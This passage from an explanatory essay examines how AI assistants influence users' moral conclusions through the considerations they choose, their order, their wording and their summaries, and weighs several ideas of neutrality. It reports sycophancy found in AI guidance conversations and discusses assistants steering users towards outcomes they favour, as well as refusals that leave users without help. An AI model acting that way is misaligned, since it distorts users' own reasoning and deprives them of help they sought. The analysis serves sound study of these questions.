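# How AI assistants influence the conclusions of human moral reflection

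## How AI assistants enter moral reflection

Moral reflection is thinking through what is right or valuable to reach a view one can stand by. People have long done this with the help of friends, clergy, teachers and books, and many now do part of it with an AI assistant, usually a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant has to choose which considerations (facts, arguments, cases or questions that bear on the matter) to raise, when to raise them, how to phrase them and how to sum up. Those choices can change what the deliberator (the person reflecting) concludes, even if everything the assistant says is true.

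Any difference of that kind is influence. Steering is influence that moves her towards an outcome which the assistant's design, instructions or dispositions favour. An assistant can influence someone heavily without steering her, just as a friend who happens to remember one story rather than another may change her decision without caring what she decides.

The usual picture of moral reflection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. He called its end point reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. Suppose she believes that she must ruin a good coat to save a child drowning in a pond, that she has no duty to spend the price of the coat on saving a child far away, and that the two cases do not differ in any morally important way. She cannot consistently hold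 all three beliefs, a conflict on which the philosopher Peter Singer built a famous argument. She might decide that she owes distant strangers more than she thought, that distance matters after all, or, less comfortably, that saving the drowning child is generous but not required. Noticing the conflict does not settle which belief she should give up, and a well-chosen example or question from someone else can determine her choice.

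Idealised deliberation is the reflection a person would carry out with more time, information and care than she has. People appeal to it casually when they ask what they would think if they were less angry or had seen the place for themselves. Small improvements in reflection are easy to imagine. Someone deciding whether to give to a charity might learn that it spends its money better than she had assumed, or realise that her reluctance comes mostly from irritation with a brother who talks about his own giving. Fully idealised deliberation is harder to imagine, because a being with all the relevant information would think so differently from her that she might not recognise its conclusions as her own.

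Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, so on their view a one-sided conversation with an AI assistant may lead a person to miss a moral truth. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, and some of them hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after idealised deliberation. On this view, her conclusion can be compared only with others she might have reached by reflecting differently, so it can be judged only by the quality of her reflection.

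### Who takes moral questions to an assistant

Figures for moral questions alone are hard to find, but several counts from 2026 come close. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a random million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do. Ethics was one of nine topics. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the guidance conversations, so at most about 1.4% of the 639,000 were mainly about ethics. This understates how often people raise moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Someone who asks whether she may leave a sick husband, for example, would probably count under relationships.

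Surveys of people give larger shares than counts of conversations do. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults used AI for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 31% had used it to explore family matters and 26% to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. The 26% amount to about 7% of all US adults, which is a minimum because the survey did not ask everyone else about beliefs. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that only one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support, which suggests that the 27% rests on a broad definition. In Britain, the Oxford Internet Institute reports that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. The 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) do not represent the public, since 43% used chatbots several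 times a day, but 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week.

In an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, more than half of the adults who had taken personal or relationship questions to AI found it more helpful than their friends or family, Christian Daily International reported in *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. People who ask AI for advice may still consult others. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) studied 695 Americans and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples). The main explanation in their data was that such people seek moral advice from many sources, and the second was that they believe chatbots have authority on moral matters.

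Some users rely on the assistant much more heavily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a group of exchanges in which people repeatedly asked questions like "am I doing the right thing" about spending, dating or drinking, and then adopted the assistant's moral vocabulary. Transcripts alone cannot establish whether an assistant changed anyone's mind, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its own data. Experiments suggest that assistants can do so. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from short conversations, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift in people's priorities after conversations in which the model had not been given the task of persuading them.

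Friends also influence moral thinking, but different friends influence it in different ways. A tendency of one widely used AI model can recur across a great many conversations at once. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure that Zheng and colleagues cite.

### Why people want the help

People ordinarily have good reasons for consulting an AI assistant about a moral question. They may lack facts that the assistant can supply in seconds. They may never have heard the best argument against their view, or may not have noticed that two of their beliefs conflict. They may have nobody else to ask, or nobody they could ask without embarrassment.

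Philosophers have proposed "artificial moral assistants", AI systems meant to improve people's moral thinking. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) review this literature in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* and arrange the designs by how much of the thinking the machine does. At one extreme, the machine works out what is right and the person does it. Ethicists do not agree on a theory that such a machine could apply. A person who hands over her moral decisions also stops exercising the abilities she would need to make them, so she might act better without getting better at moral judgment.

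Alternatively, a machine can help while the person decides. Savulescu, Maslen and Giubilini proposed a version in which the user supplies her own principles and the system recommends the action that fits them best. This avoids imposing a theory on her, but a system that only applies principles she already accepts can become an echo chamber. If its designers rule out the worst principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, they have taken a moral position after all. The user also takes no part in the reasoning after stating her principles.

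Lara and Deckers therefore proposed a "Socratic" assistant, which supports the user's own deliberation by presenting the relevant considerations. Galatolo and colleagues agree, and add that the assistant must explain its reasoning explicitly and offer "all the moral considerations necessary to make an informed decision". Much of the appeal of AI-assisted reflection lies in this ideal. But nearly any serious moral question involves more considerations than a person has time to take in, so someone or something has to choose which ones to present.

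Another reason for wanting such help concerns AI systems far more capable than today's assistants. People cannot write down everything they value, and what they would write today may be mistaken by their own standards, so some proposals for advanced AI would have it act on the results of better reflection. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then pursue that. Another approach leaves the reflection to people. AI systems would help them think, protect their interests against competitors in the meantime, and act on what they finally decide.

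The second arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the help, because any bias in the conversation carries over into the instructions. A woman who gives away too much or too little after a one-sided talk with her assistant can reconsider next year, but people who have told a powerful system to make their present values permanent may not be able to.

### Four channels that need no falsehood

An assistant can influence a person's conclusion without saying anything untrue, through the points it selects, their order, its wording and its summaries. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) lists reporting a colleague, caring for a relative and passing on something told in confidence among the moral questions that people bring to chatbots. Each of these questions gives an assistant many opportunities to influence the conclusion in these ways.

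Selection affects which options a person considers, as well as which arguments about them. For example, a man might ask an assistant whether to report a colleague for padding expenses. The assistant correctly explains the company's policy, the unfairness to honest staff and the protections for people who report misconduct. But it does not mention that he could speak to the colleague first, and he does not think of this himself. Galatolo and colleagues propose a formal model in which the assistant first reduces everything a person could do to a short set of relevant responses. The later steps examine only that set.

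Psychologists call it an order effect when the same material leads to a different judgment because it is presented in a different order. For example, a daughter wonders whether her father should move into a care home, and an AI assistant mentions that he has fallen twice at night and that he wants to stay in his own house. If the assistant opens with the falls, she may see his wish as a risk to manage. If it opens with his wish, she may see the falls as a problem that a handrail could solve.

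Wording, also known as framing, is the choice among descriptions of the same facts. For example, "betray a confidence" and "tell his sister what she needs to know" may describe the same phone call. The influence of wording can begin with the person seeking advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on the same conflict stayed fairly stable under superficial changes to the text but shifted markedly when the point of view changed. A person who describes a quarrel from her own point of view may therefore get advice that repeats her own slant.

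AI assistants can also influence moral reflection by summarizing it. For example, a woman might spend forty minutes discussing whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan, and the assistant might end with a summary that has three sentences about trust and half a sentence about the brother's children. She will probably remember the summary better than the discussion. The assistant is again choosing what to include and how to word it, but the material now includes her own earlier thoughts, and she may mistake a slightly altered version of them for what she said.

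Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can work through any of these channels. An assistant can select the considerations that favour what the user already wants to do, or put them last, where the user is more likely to remember them. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of its guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures come from an automatic grader that checked for signs such as excessive praise and a failure to push back, so it could miss a reply that left out a consideration that would have changed the user's mind.

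An assistant that didn't flatter users would still have to choose what to include in a reply, what to leave out, and what to put first. Some people therefore doubt that an assistant could be neutral even in principle.

### Ten considerations and time for four

A numerical example makes these influences easier to compare. Suppose a person asks an assistant whether she must give a tenth of her income to strangers. Ten true considerations bear on her question, five for and five against. Each has a weight, a number for how strongly it moves her once she has heard it.

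| Weight | For giving a tenth | Weight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The money could save lives at modest cost to her | −1.0 | Her mother will probably need care that only she can pay for |
| 0.8 | She would ruin a coat to save a drowning child, and sees no difference that distance makes | −0.8 | The same argument seems to demand far more than a tenth |
| 0.6 | Her income is high by world standards | −0.6 | She did nothing to cause the strangers' poverty |
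| 0.4 | Others on her income give a tenth and live comfortably | −0.4 | Some aid fails to do what donors intend |
| 0.2 | Several religious traditions have long asked for a tithe | −0.2 | Most people she respects give less |

She has time to hear four. Let S be the sum of the weights she has heard. Her chance of concluding that yes, she must give the tenth, is then

1/(1 + e^(−S)).

This is the logistic function, which turns a score of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. If she heard only the strongest consideration in favour, S would be 1.0 and her chance of a yes would be about 73%. Hearing only about the tithing traditions would make it 55%. If she could hear all ten considerations, as a stand-in for idealised deliberation, the weights would cancel, S would be 0, and her chance would be 50%.

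Suppose an assistant with no preference happens to mention the lives saved (1.0), the comfortable givers (0.4), her lack of responsibility for the poverty (−0.6) and the people she respects (−0.2). S is then 0.6, and her chance of a yes is about 65%. Although the assistant gave her two true considerations on each side and was not steering her, she is still 15 percentage points from where the full hearing would have left her.

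The example is an illustration, not a theory of moral thought. Real considerations do not have fixed weights that can be added up. The drowning child will matter more to someone who has just learned how cheaply a distant life can be saved, and much of reflection consists in deciding that something should matter less than it did. The example gives the two sides equal weight so that any departure from the full hearing is easy to see. The 50% does not imply that the question has no answer or that she ought to be undecided.

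The formula also captures only selection, because S is the same regardless of the order or wording of her four considerations. Representing order effects would require each consideration's weight to depend on its place in the sequence, and representing framing would require the weight to depend on the phrasing.

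## Whether an assistant can be neutral

The assistant in the example of the tenth had no preference but influenced the woman's conclusion. Whether it was neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

An assistant might be neutral in that it doesn't aim to move the user towards any particular conclusion. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, similarly defines neutrality as not taking a position, although an assistant that takes no position could still choose material that favours one. Neutrality can also mean giving each side the same space and an equally strong presentation. Some people mean that the user reaches the same conclusion she would have reached without the assistant. Others mean that the assistant follows a procedure the user would accept, even if that procedure treats the sides unequally.

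### One question and four neutral replies

Suppose the woman has thought of only two of her ten considerations before she opens the assistant. Her mother will probably need care that only she can pay for (−1.0), and most people she respects give less than a tenth (−0.2). S is −1.2, so her chance of concluding that she must give the tenth is 23%. Without the assistant, she would have stopped there. She has time to hear two more considerations. She tells the assistant that she suspects she is looking for excuses, and asks for the strongest case for giving.

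| What the assistant does | What it adds | S | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no aim, and mentions the first two considerations that come up | The comfortable givers (0.4), the tithing traditions (0.2) | −0.6 | 35% |
| Gives each side one consideration of equal weight | The drowning child (0.8), the worry that the argument demands far more (−0.8) | −1.2 | 23% |
| Evens up everything she has heard so far | The lives saved (1.0), the tithing traditions (0.2) | 0 | 50% |
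| Does what she asked | The lives saved (1.0), the drowning child (0.8) | 0.6 | 65% |

Each of these replies is neutral in some sense, but her chance of saying yes ranges from 23% to 65% depending on which one she gets. The most one-sided reply changes her chance the most, but it is also the only one that follows the procedure she chose. The reply with one consideration on each side treats the sides equally and leaves her conclusion unchanged. An assistant designed to protect her savings might choose that same reply, and it would then be steering her.

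Equal treatment could mean balancing the assistant's own reply or balancing everything the user has heard. The assistant also has to decide how many sides there are. A user asking whether to give away a tenth of her income could instead give a hundredth, or give her time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) distinguishes neutrality from fairness, which people often take to demand more. It notes that democratic theorists care about who controls a decision by choosing the evidence, its framing and the participants. A user who has heard one side all her life may reasonably think that an evenly divided reply is unfair to the other.

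Accepting a procedure is also ambiguous, because she may accept it at one time and not at another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) raises this problem about nudges, which change how people encounter their options but leave them free to choose. He holds that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, and asks whether that means their judgment before the nudge or after it. A nudge may change what they want, or the presentation may have created the preference. The woman might refuse in advance to watch an hour of film about sick children, watch it anyway, and be glad afterward. Her gladness is weak evidence that the film was a fair way to help her think, because the film may have produced it.

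Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes that advice from a better-informed version of oneself must at least be justifiable, in principle, to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. Similarly, an assistant's designers should be able to justify its procedure to a user before she knows what conclusion it will produce, and without relying on that conclusion. They would also have to choose how to word the justification, but people may find it easier to judge a procedure fairly when they can't yet see whom it favours.

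### The argument that neutrality is impossible

The case against neutral assistance has four premises:

1. An assistant cannot raise everything that bears on a serious moral question.
2. Whatever it does raise comes in some order and some wording.
3. The person's conclusion varies with the selection, the order and the wording.
4. The facts do not single out one selection, order or wording as the default.

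When a person thinks through a moral question with an assistant, her conclusion depends partly on choices the assistant makes that the facts do not settle. If neutrality means having no such influence, no assistant can be neutral.

An assistant can raise everything relevant to a small question. A man who has forgotten that he promised his sister the spare room may need only one reminder. For larger questions, an assistant may be unable to do this even with more time. Shemmer describes an objection by David Sobel and Connie Rosati to the idea of a fully informed person. To know everything relevant about how to live, she would have to know how events feel to people with very different lives, and she cannot occupy conflicting points of view at once. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, thinks she has shown only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests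 that full information could instead mean all the information a person is capable of having. This is a more sensible target for an assistant, but it is still more than fits into a conversation.

The claim that an assistant can't avoid choosing an order and wording is harder to dispute. An assistant could put the considerations in two columns, or phrase each fact in three ways, but the user would still read one column first, and the assistant would still have chosen those three phrasings from many.

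Whether these choices change a person's conclusion is an empirical question, and sometimes they don't. Someone who asks whether he may read a friend's diary aloud at a party will probably reach the same answer however the assistant arranges the conversation. We can add such a case to the numerical example. Suppose the woman learns that she holds the money in trust for her mother, and this consideration has a weight of −5. If it is among the four she hears, the three strongest considerations in favour can raise S only to −2.6, and her chance of a yes is at most 7%. If the assistant leaves out the trust and gives her the four strongest considerations in favour, her chance is 94%. Her conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the assistant mentions the trust, so a designer who wants to limit influence might begin by looking for considerations whose absence would change the answer.

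A conclusion can also be robust because nothing would change it. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive exposure to the relevant facts. Sennett objects in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that this makes a compulsive eater's desire rational if full awareness of the dangers of overeating has no effect on it. Robustness shows that the assistant made little difference to a conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion is good.

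Philosophers have given the most attention to the claim that the facts single out no default, partly because of Brandt. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire. To find this out, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, at an appropriate time and in what Brandt called an "ideally vivid way". Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result. Sennett lists what he excluded: other people's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. These exclusions would make a fairly good first draft of the rules for a neutral assistant.

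Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that representing the same facts in different ways can change what a person wants. The woman could think of her gift as a tenth of her income, as about five weeks' work a year, or as the family's summer holiday. If the holiday costs as much as the gift, all three descriptions are true, and none uses words of praise or blame. Yet she may feel differently about giving up the holiday than about giving up a tenth of her income. Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't help, because she can picture the cancelled holiday as vividly as the clinic her money would fund. So there may be several correct answers to the question of what she would want if she vividly represented the facts.

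*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), an article about well-being, offers a partial reply. Sobel considers a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They can justify each step without favouring any flavour, because it gives her a more accurate idea of what eating the ice cream would be like. The same aim of accuracy would rule out many ways of presenting a moral question. An assistant that describes the gift in pounds per month and its benefits in lives per decade makes the two hard to compare, and it can correct this without favouring any decision.

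But accuracy narrows the options without leaving only one. Norlin, explaining Rosati, notes that tasting liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, whereas choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others changes what she can appreciate. Moral reflection often has some of this second effect. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. Someone else with the same information could reasonably remain unconverted. If even complete and accurate information can leave two reasonable conclusions open, an assistant that has time to raise only four considerations cannot choose them by accuracy alone.

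The argument therefore rules out one kind of neutrality: an assistant cannot avoid having some influence on questions where the person's conclusion depends on presentation. The premises do not show that the assistant must have an aim, or that it cannot follow a procedure the person would accept.

### Unavoidable influence and avoidable steering

Economists and lawyers had a similar argument about government policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called the way options are presented to people "choice architecture", and claimed that some of it is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and customers take more of whatever is first. Thaler and Sunstein argued that since the manager will influence customers anyway, she may as well arrange the food to make them better off. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives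 their example of a car park whose exit gate stays shut until drivers take back their credit cards. Drivers lose fewer cards and can still do everything they could before.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, among others, replied that something will always influence people's choices, but it does not follow that someone must deliberately shape them. A manager who puts the fruit first because it spoils fastest influences her customers, but she is steering them only if she puts it there to make them eat fruit. Someone can therefore object to steering while accepting that the fruit's position will always have some influence.

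A cafeteria manager who has read research showing that customers take more of whatever comes first may find it harder to deny responsibility for the effect, since she knows that any arrangement she chooses will have one. But foreseeing an effect is different from choosing something in order to produce it, and she could still arrange the food by what spoils fastest or by tossing a coin.

The reply also applies to AI assistants, but a language model may favour an outcome that nobody at the company intended, because its training data or the people who rated its answers leaned that way. On the definition used here, such a disposition is enough for steering. A developer can honestly say that it never told its model to promote charitable giving, even though the model regularly picks considerations that promote it. Testing the model's choices across many conversations would therefore provide better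 evidence of steering than the developer's intentions. Helpful design is also easier to identify in the car park than in moral questions, because practically every driver wants the card back. Thaler and Sunstein's case for helpful architecture is weakest where people disagree about what would count as help.

### Approximating neutrality

The fullest recent treatment of neutrality in language models concerns politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality is impossible but that developers can make models more or less neutral. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees.

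They argue that neutrality is impossible for several reasons. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also political. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether an action was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are partly hidden. Training data are biased, and a model's output is partly random, so the model could be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer.

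The lack of a neutral midpoint is a much smaller problem for an assistant that describes several views than for one that announces a view. An assistant could also be neutral even if its neutrality is hard to check. Fisher and colleagues concede that one form of neutrality may be possible. This is neutrality of justification, which requires that the case for a political principle not assume that one way of life is better than another. People will want this kind of neutrality only if they already accept values such as tolerance. An assistant could adopt a similar rule and choose what to raise without assuming an answer to the user's question.

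They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the AI systems that people use.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help, and may miss something she needs to know |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
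| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all the reasonable viewpoints | Someone must decide which are reasonable, and the answer may be too long to take in |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the bias | The biased answer can still influence her |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | It ignores what is particular to her |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | It may entrench that leaning |
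| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users who know about a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | They may get contradictory answers, or too many |

Fisher and colleagues formally define uniform and reflective neutrality. Uniform neutrality requires that M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M(x|K) is the model's answer to question x given information K about one user, and L is the same kind of information about another. The two users therefore get roughly the same answer. Reflective neutrality requires roughly the reverse, with a different model for each user's bias. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. A developer cannot fully satisfy both conditions, and neither seems right by itself for moral reflection. The woman would get no useful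 help from an assistant that ignored her mother, but her existing leaning would only be reinforced if the assistant repeated it back to her.

Reasonable pluralism is the closest of the eight to what philosophers want from a Socratic assistant, but it depends heavily on which views count as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, all now superseded, partly to see when each would offer several viewpoints. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of its answers. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers had decided that a plain answer was best, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreement in a small human check was 75%.

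Claude's answers on human rights were more neutral if basic rights are open to reasonable dispute, and just worse if they are not. The researchers describe their choices of the desired response as subjective. Before an assistant can treat the sides of a moral question equally, someone has to decide that more than one side is worth hearing, which is partly a moral decision.

### What developers ask of their models

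OpenAI publishes rules about neutrality for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in a document it calls a constitution. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They listed selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as possible ways of steering. These rules mainly treated neutrality as having no aim, but they also required some equal treatment, because the assistant was supposed to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly.

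Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asked Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on the most divisive political topics to itself, while avoiding false balance where the evidence is clear. It put more emphasis on how people think over time. It asked Claude to encourage independent thinking, and it treated reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is close to the idea of a procedure the person would accept, and it raises the same difficulty about when she must endorse it. Anthropic gave the number of people who talk to Claude as one reason for restraint.

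Neither company's rules could determine which four considerations an assistant should give the woman. An assistant can't avoid selective emphasis without some idea of the proper emphasis, or be balanced without knowing what the sides are and how much weight each deserves. The rules are more useful for ruling out clear failures, such as always omitting one side's best argument. They also describe what the companies want, and a model may not follow them. For example, Anthropic found sycophancy in its own guidance conversations, which is hard to reconcile with encouraging independent thought.

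### What she would have thought anyway

The most modest form of neutrality seems to be leaving a person with the conclusion she would have reached without the assistant. This requires a single such conclusion to compare against, and there may not be one.

The earlier table was based on the assumption that the woman would have stopped after two considerations, with a 23% chance of saying yes. Suppose instead that she would have slept on the question and, by chance, thought of two more of the remaining eight. Of the 28 possible pairs, the least favourable to giving would leave her chance of saying yes at 7% and the most favourable at 65%. The average is 31% if all the pairs are equally likely. A radio programme about famine that evening might have brought one pair to mind, and a phone call from her mother another. The wording she met without an assistant would also have depended on chance,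 since she might have read the same fact in a charity's leaflet or in a newspaper's complaint about charities.

An assistant could aim for the average by always giving her the lives saved (1.0) and her lack of responsibility for the strangers' poverty (−0.6), which together bring her chance of saying yes to 31%. If ten thousand women in her position used this assistant, about as many would say yes as before, but they would all base their decisions on the same four considerations instead of on varied reasons. Whether this is neutral depends on whether the baseline is how many women reach each conclusion or the thinking that leads them there.

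The baseline is even harder to define for regular users. Someone who has discussed her family, work and beliefs with an assistant for two years already reasons partly from considerations it raised. What she would have concluded "without the assistant" could mean without today's conversation or without having used it at all during those two years.

The baseline is also not obviously worth preserving. It is a 23% chance based on one serious worry and what her friends do, and she consulted the assistant because she suspected this was not enough. It may be better to compare the conclusion she reaches with the assistant to the one she would reach after hearing everything, which in the example is a 50% chance. This comparison also has a weakness, because the conclusion of even a very long reflection may depend on how the reflection proceeds. A designer can still compare procedures without taking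 a view on what she would have thought alone, for instance by asking how far her conclusion would move if the assistant had picked a different set of four equally defensible considerations.

### Silence

Refusing to answer might seem safer for an assistant if everything it says may influence the user, and refusal does treat the sides equally as long as it is consistent. But Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that declines only one side's questions is biased as a system, even though each refusal looks harmless on its own.

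Their claim that inaction favours the stronger side also applies to one person's thinking, where the stronger side is usually the one she thought of first. If the assistant declines to discuss giving a tenth, the woman keeps her two considerations against giving and her 23%. She may also infer something from the refusal. A man who asks whether he may stop visiting his abusive father, and is told that the assistant can't discuss this, might conclude that decent people don't ask such questions.

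The same problem arises when an assistant answers factual questions and leaves the moral ones to the user. Fisher and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies only with the current share, 30%, may seem to approve of it. Likewise, if the woman asks how much she should give and the assistant tells her only what people on her income usually give, the figure is accurate but strengthens one of the two considerations she already had.

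An assistant's silence on a moral question is easier to defend when the user has asked for it. Someone who wants to work out her own view before hearing others can tell the assistant to check her arithmetic and otherwise keep quiet, and an assistant that complies is following a procedure she accepts. If the assistant decides on its own to stay out of the moral question, it can at least tell her so and say that there are considerations she has not mentioned. This will probably influence her a little too, since she may go and look for them.

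## Which influences count against a conclusion

Suppose a woman talks with an AI assistant and comes away convinced that she must give a tenth of her income to charity. Few people would object if the assistant persuaded her by describing a drowning child she would ruin her coat to save, but many would object if it did so by saying that someone as generous as she is would surely give. The assistant influenced her in both cases, so anyone who objects only to the flattery needs a standard that distinguishes them.

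Philosophers and AI researchers have variously suggested that an influence on a person's moral conclusions might be acceptable if it brings them closer to the truth, if it works through reasons they can assess, if the same method could not have persuaded them of just any conclusion, or if they endorse the process.

### Closeness to the truth

Truth is a good standard for judging an influence when people can check the answer. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, a reduction that had not changed significantly two months later. The chatbot influenced these people heavily, but hardly anyone would count that against their new opinions.

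Moral conclusions can't be checked against a list of known correct answers, but a moral realist can still say that an influence is bad if it would have led someone to the same conclusion whether or not that conclusion was true. Suppose a woman decides to give to a charity after talking with an AI assistant. She can partly test for this kind of influence by imagining different facts. If the same conversation would have convinced her to give to a charity that helps nobody, then what convinced her had little to do with the good her money does. The test is less useful for basic principles, such as whether distance matters morally, because it is unclear which facts she should imagine to be different.

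Many anti-realists cannot use the standard even in principle. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch compares reflection to reading a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to replace a weak battery, because the time doesn't depend on her watch and the watch may get it wrong. If the time were whatever her watch showed, the watch could not be wrong and she would have no such reason. Realists can likewise prefer calm and informed reflection because it is more likely to find the right answer. People who think reflection makes its own conclusions correct need some other reason to prefer it.

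Enoch argues that they don't have one, unless they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel replies that informed desires deserve authority because they respond to what the options are really like, as in his ice cream test. Enoch answers him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply lets an anti-realist object to an AI assistant that gives the woman a false idea of life on nine-tenths of her income. But it doesn't help her choose between two accurate presentations that would lead her to different conclusions.

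A realist would say that at least one of those presentations leads her into error. An anti-realist who ties value to idealised deliberation could say that both may be part of a good process, and that the assistant's choice between them may help determine what is valuable for her. This anti-realist therefore has less reason to think the influence led her into error, but may have more reason to care who controls it.

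### Reasons she can assess

Another standard is based on how the influence works. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from being persuaded by the adviser's reasons. A friend who knows nothing about bicycles can still talk a buyer out of a mountain bike by pointing out that the buyer's route to work is flat and paved. The buyer can check that, so it doesn't matter much whether she trusts the friend. By this standard, the drowning child is an acceptable influence, because the woman can think about it and reject it, but the flattery is not, because it gives her no reason to think that she owes the money.

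Some good influences are hard to describe as reasons. A man may know that $10,000 would save several people's lives and still plan to spend it on a piano, then change his mind when he pictures those people. He has learned no new facts, but many people would say he now understands the choice better. The standard also assumes that people assess the reasons they hear, and experiments cast some doubt on this.

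Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. Participants saw advice from an early version of ChatGPT, with or without a short argument. The argument did not make them more likely to follow the advice. *Justification optional*, the published version, reports the same pattern when participants believed the advice came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people welcome advice because it lets them escape from a dilemma. If so, the tendency to follow advice without needing reasons predates chatbots, though chatbots make advice much easier to get.

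Landes and colleagues gave participants everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who got altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a PhD rather than to ChatGPT made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

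In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with ordinary problems. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless to half of them. It told one participant with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version far lower than the helpful one, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the helpful version's did.

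The third study tested how much the chatbot's reasons mattered. A chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although participants who got them were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, on a scale where 50 was fully altruistic and −50 fully selfish. The absurd reasons, which included a warning that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points toward the altruistic end.

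Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. Wolff's dissertation, based on four studies, reaches a similar conclusion and describes AI advice as a way for people to save effort in moral decisions. But the third Kent study could easily have missed a small effect of good reasons. The good reasons for selling the laptop online were also mostly uses for an extra $100, which participants could have thought of themselves. An argument they had never heard might have had more effect.

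The Krügel and Kent experiments all used advisers that recommended an answer. An assistant that only raises considerations gives people less to defer to, though they may guess what it favours from the ones it raises. It can also steer them using only reasons they can assess. The woman could think carefully about each of four considerations in favour of giving and still be misled because the assistant raised none against it.

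### Methods that could persuade her of anything

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a standard that might apply here. If a speaker's delivery would have convinced the woman of any claim, then its convincing her of this one is not evidence that the claim is right. The same is true of an imagined pattern of pixels that could implant any belief in whoever looked at it.

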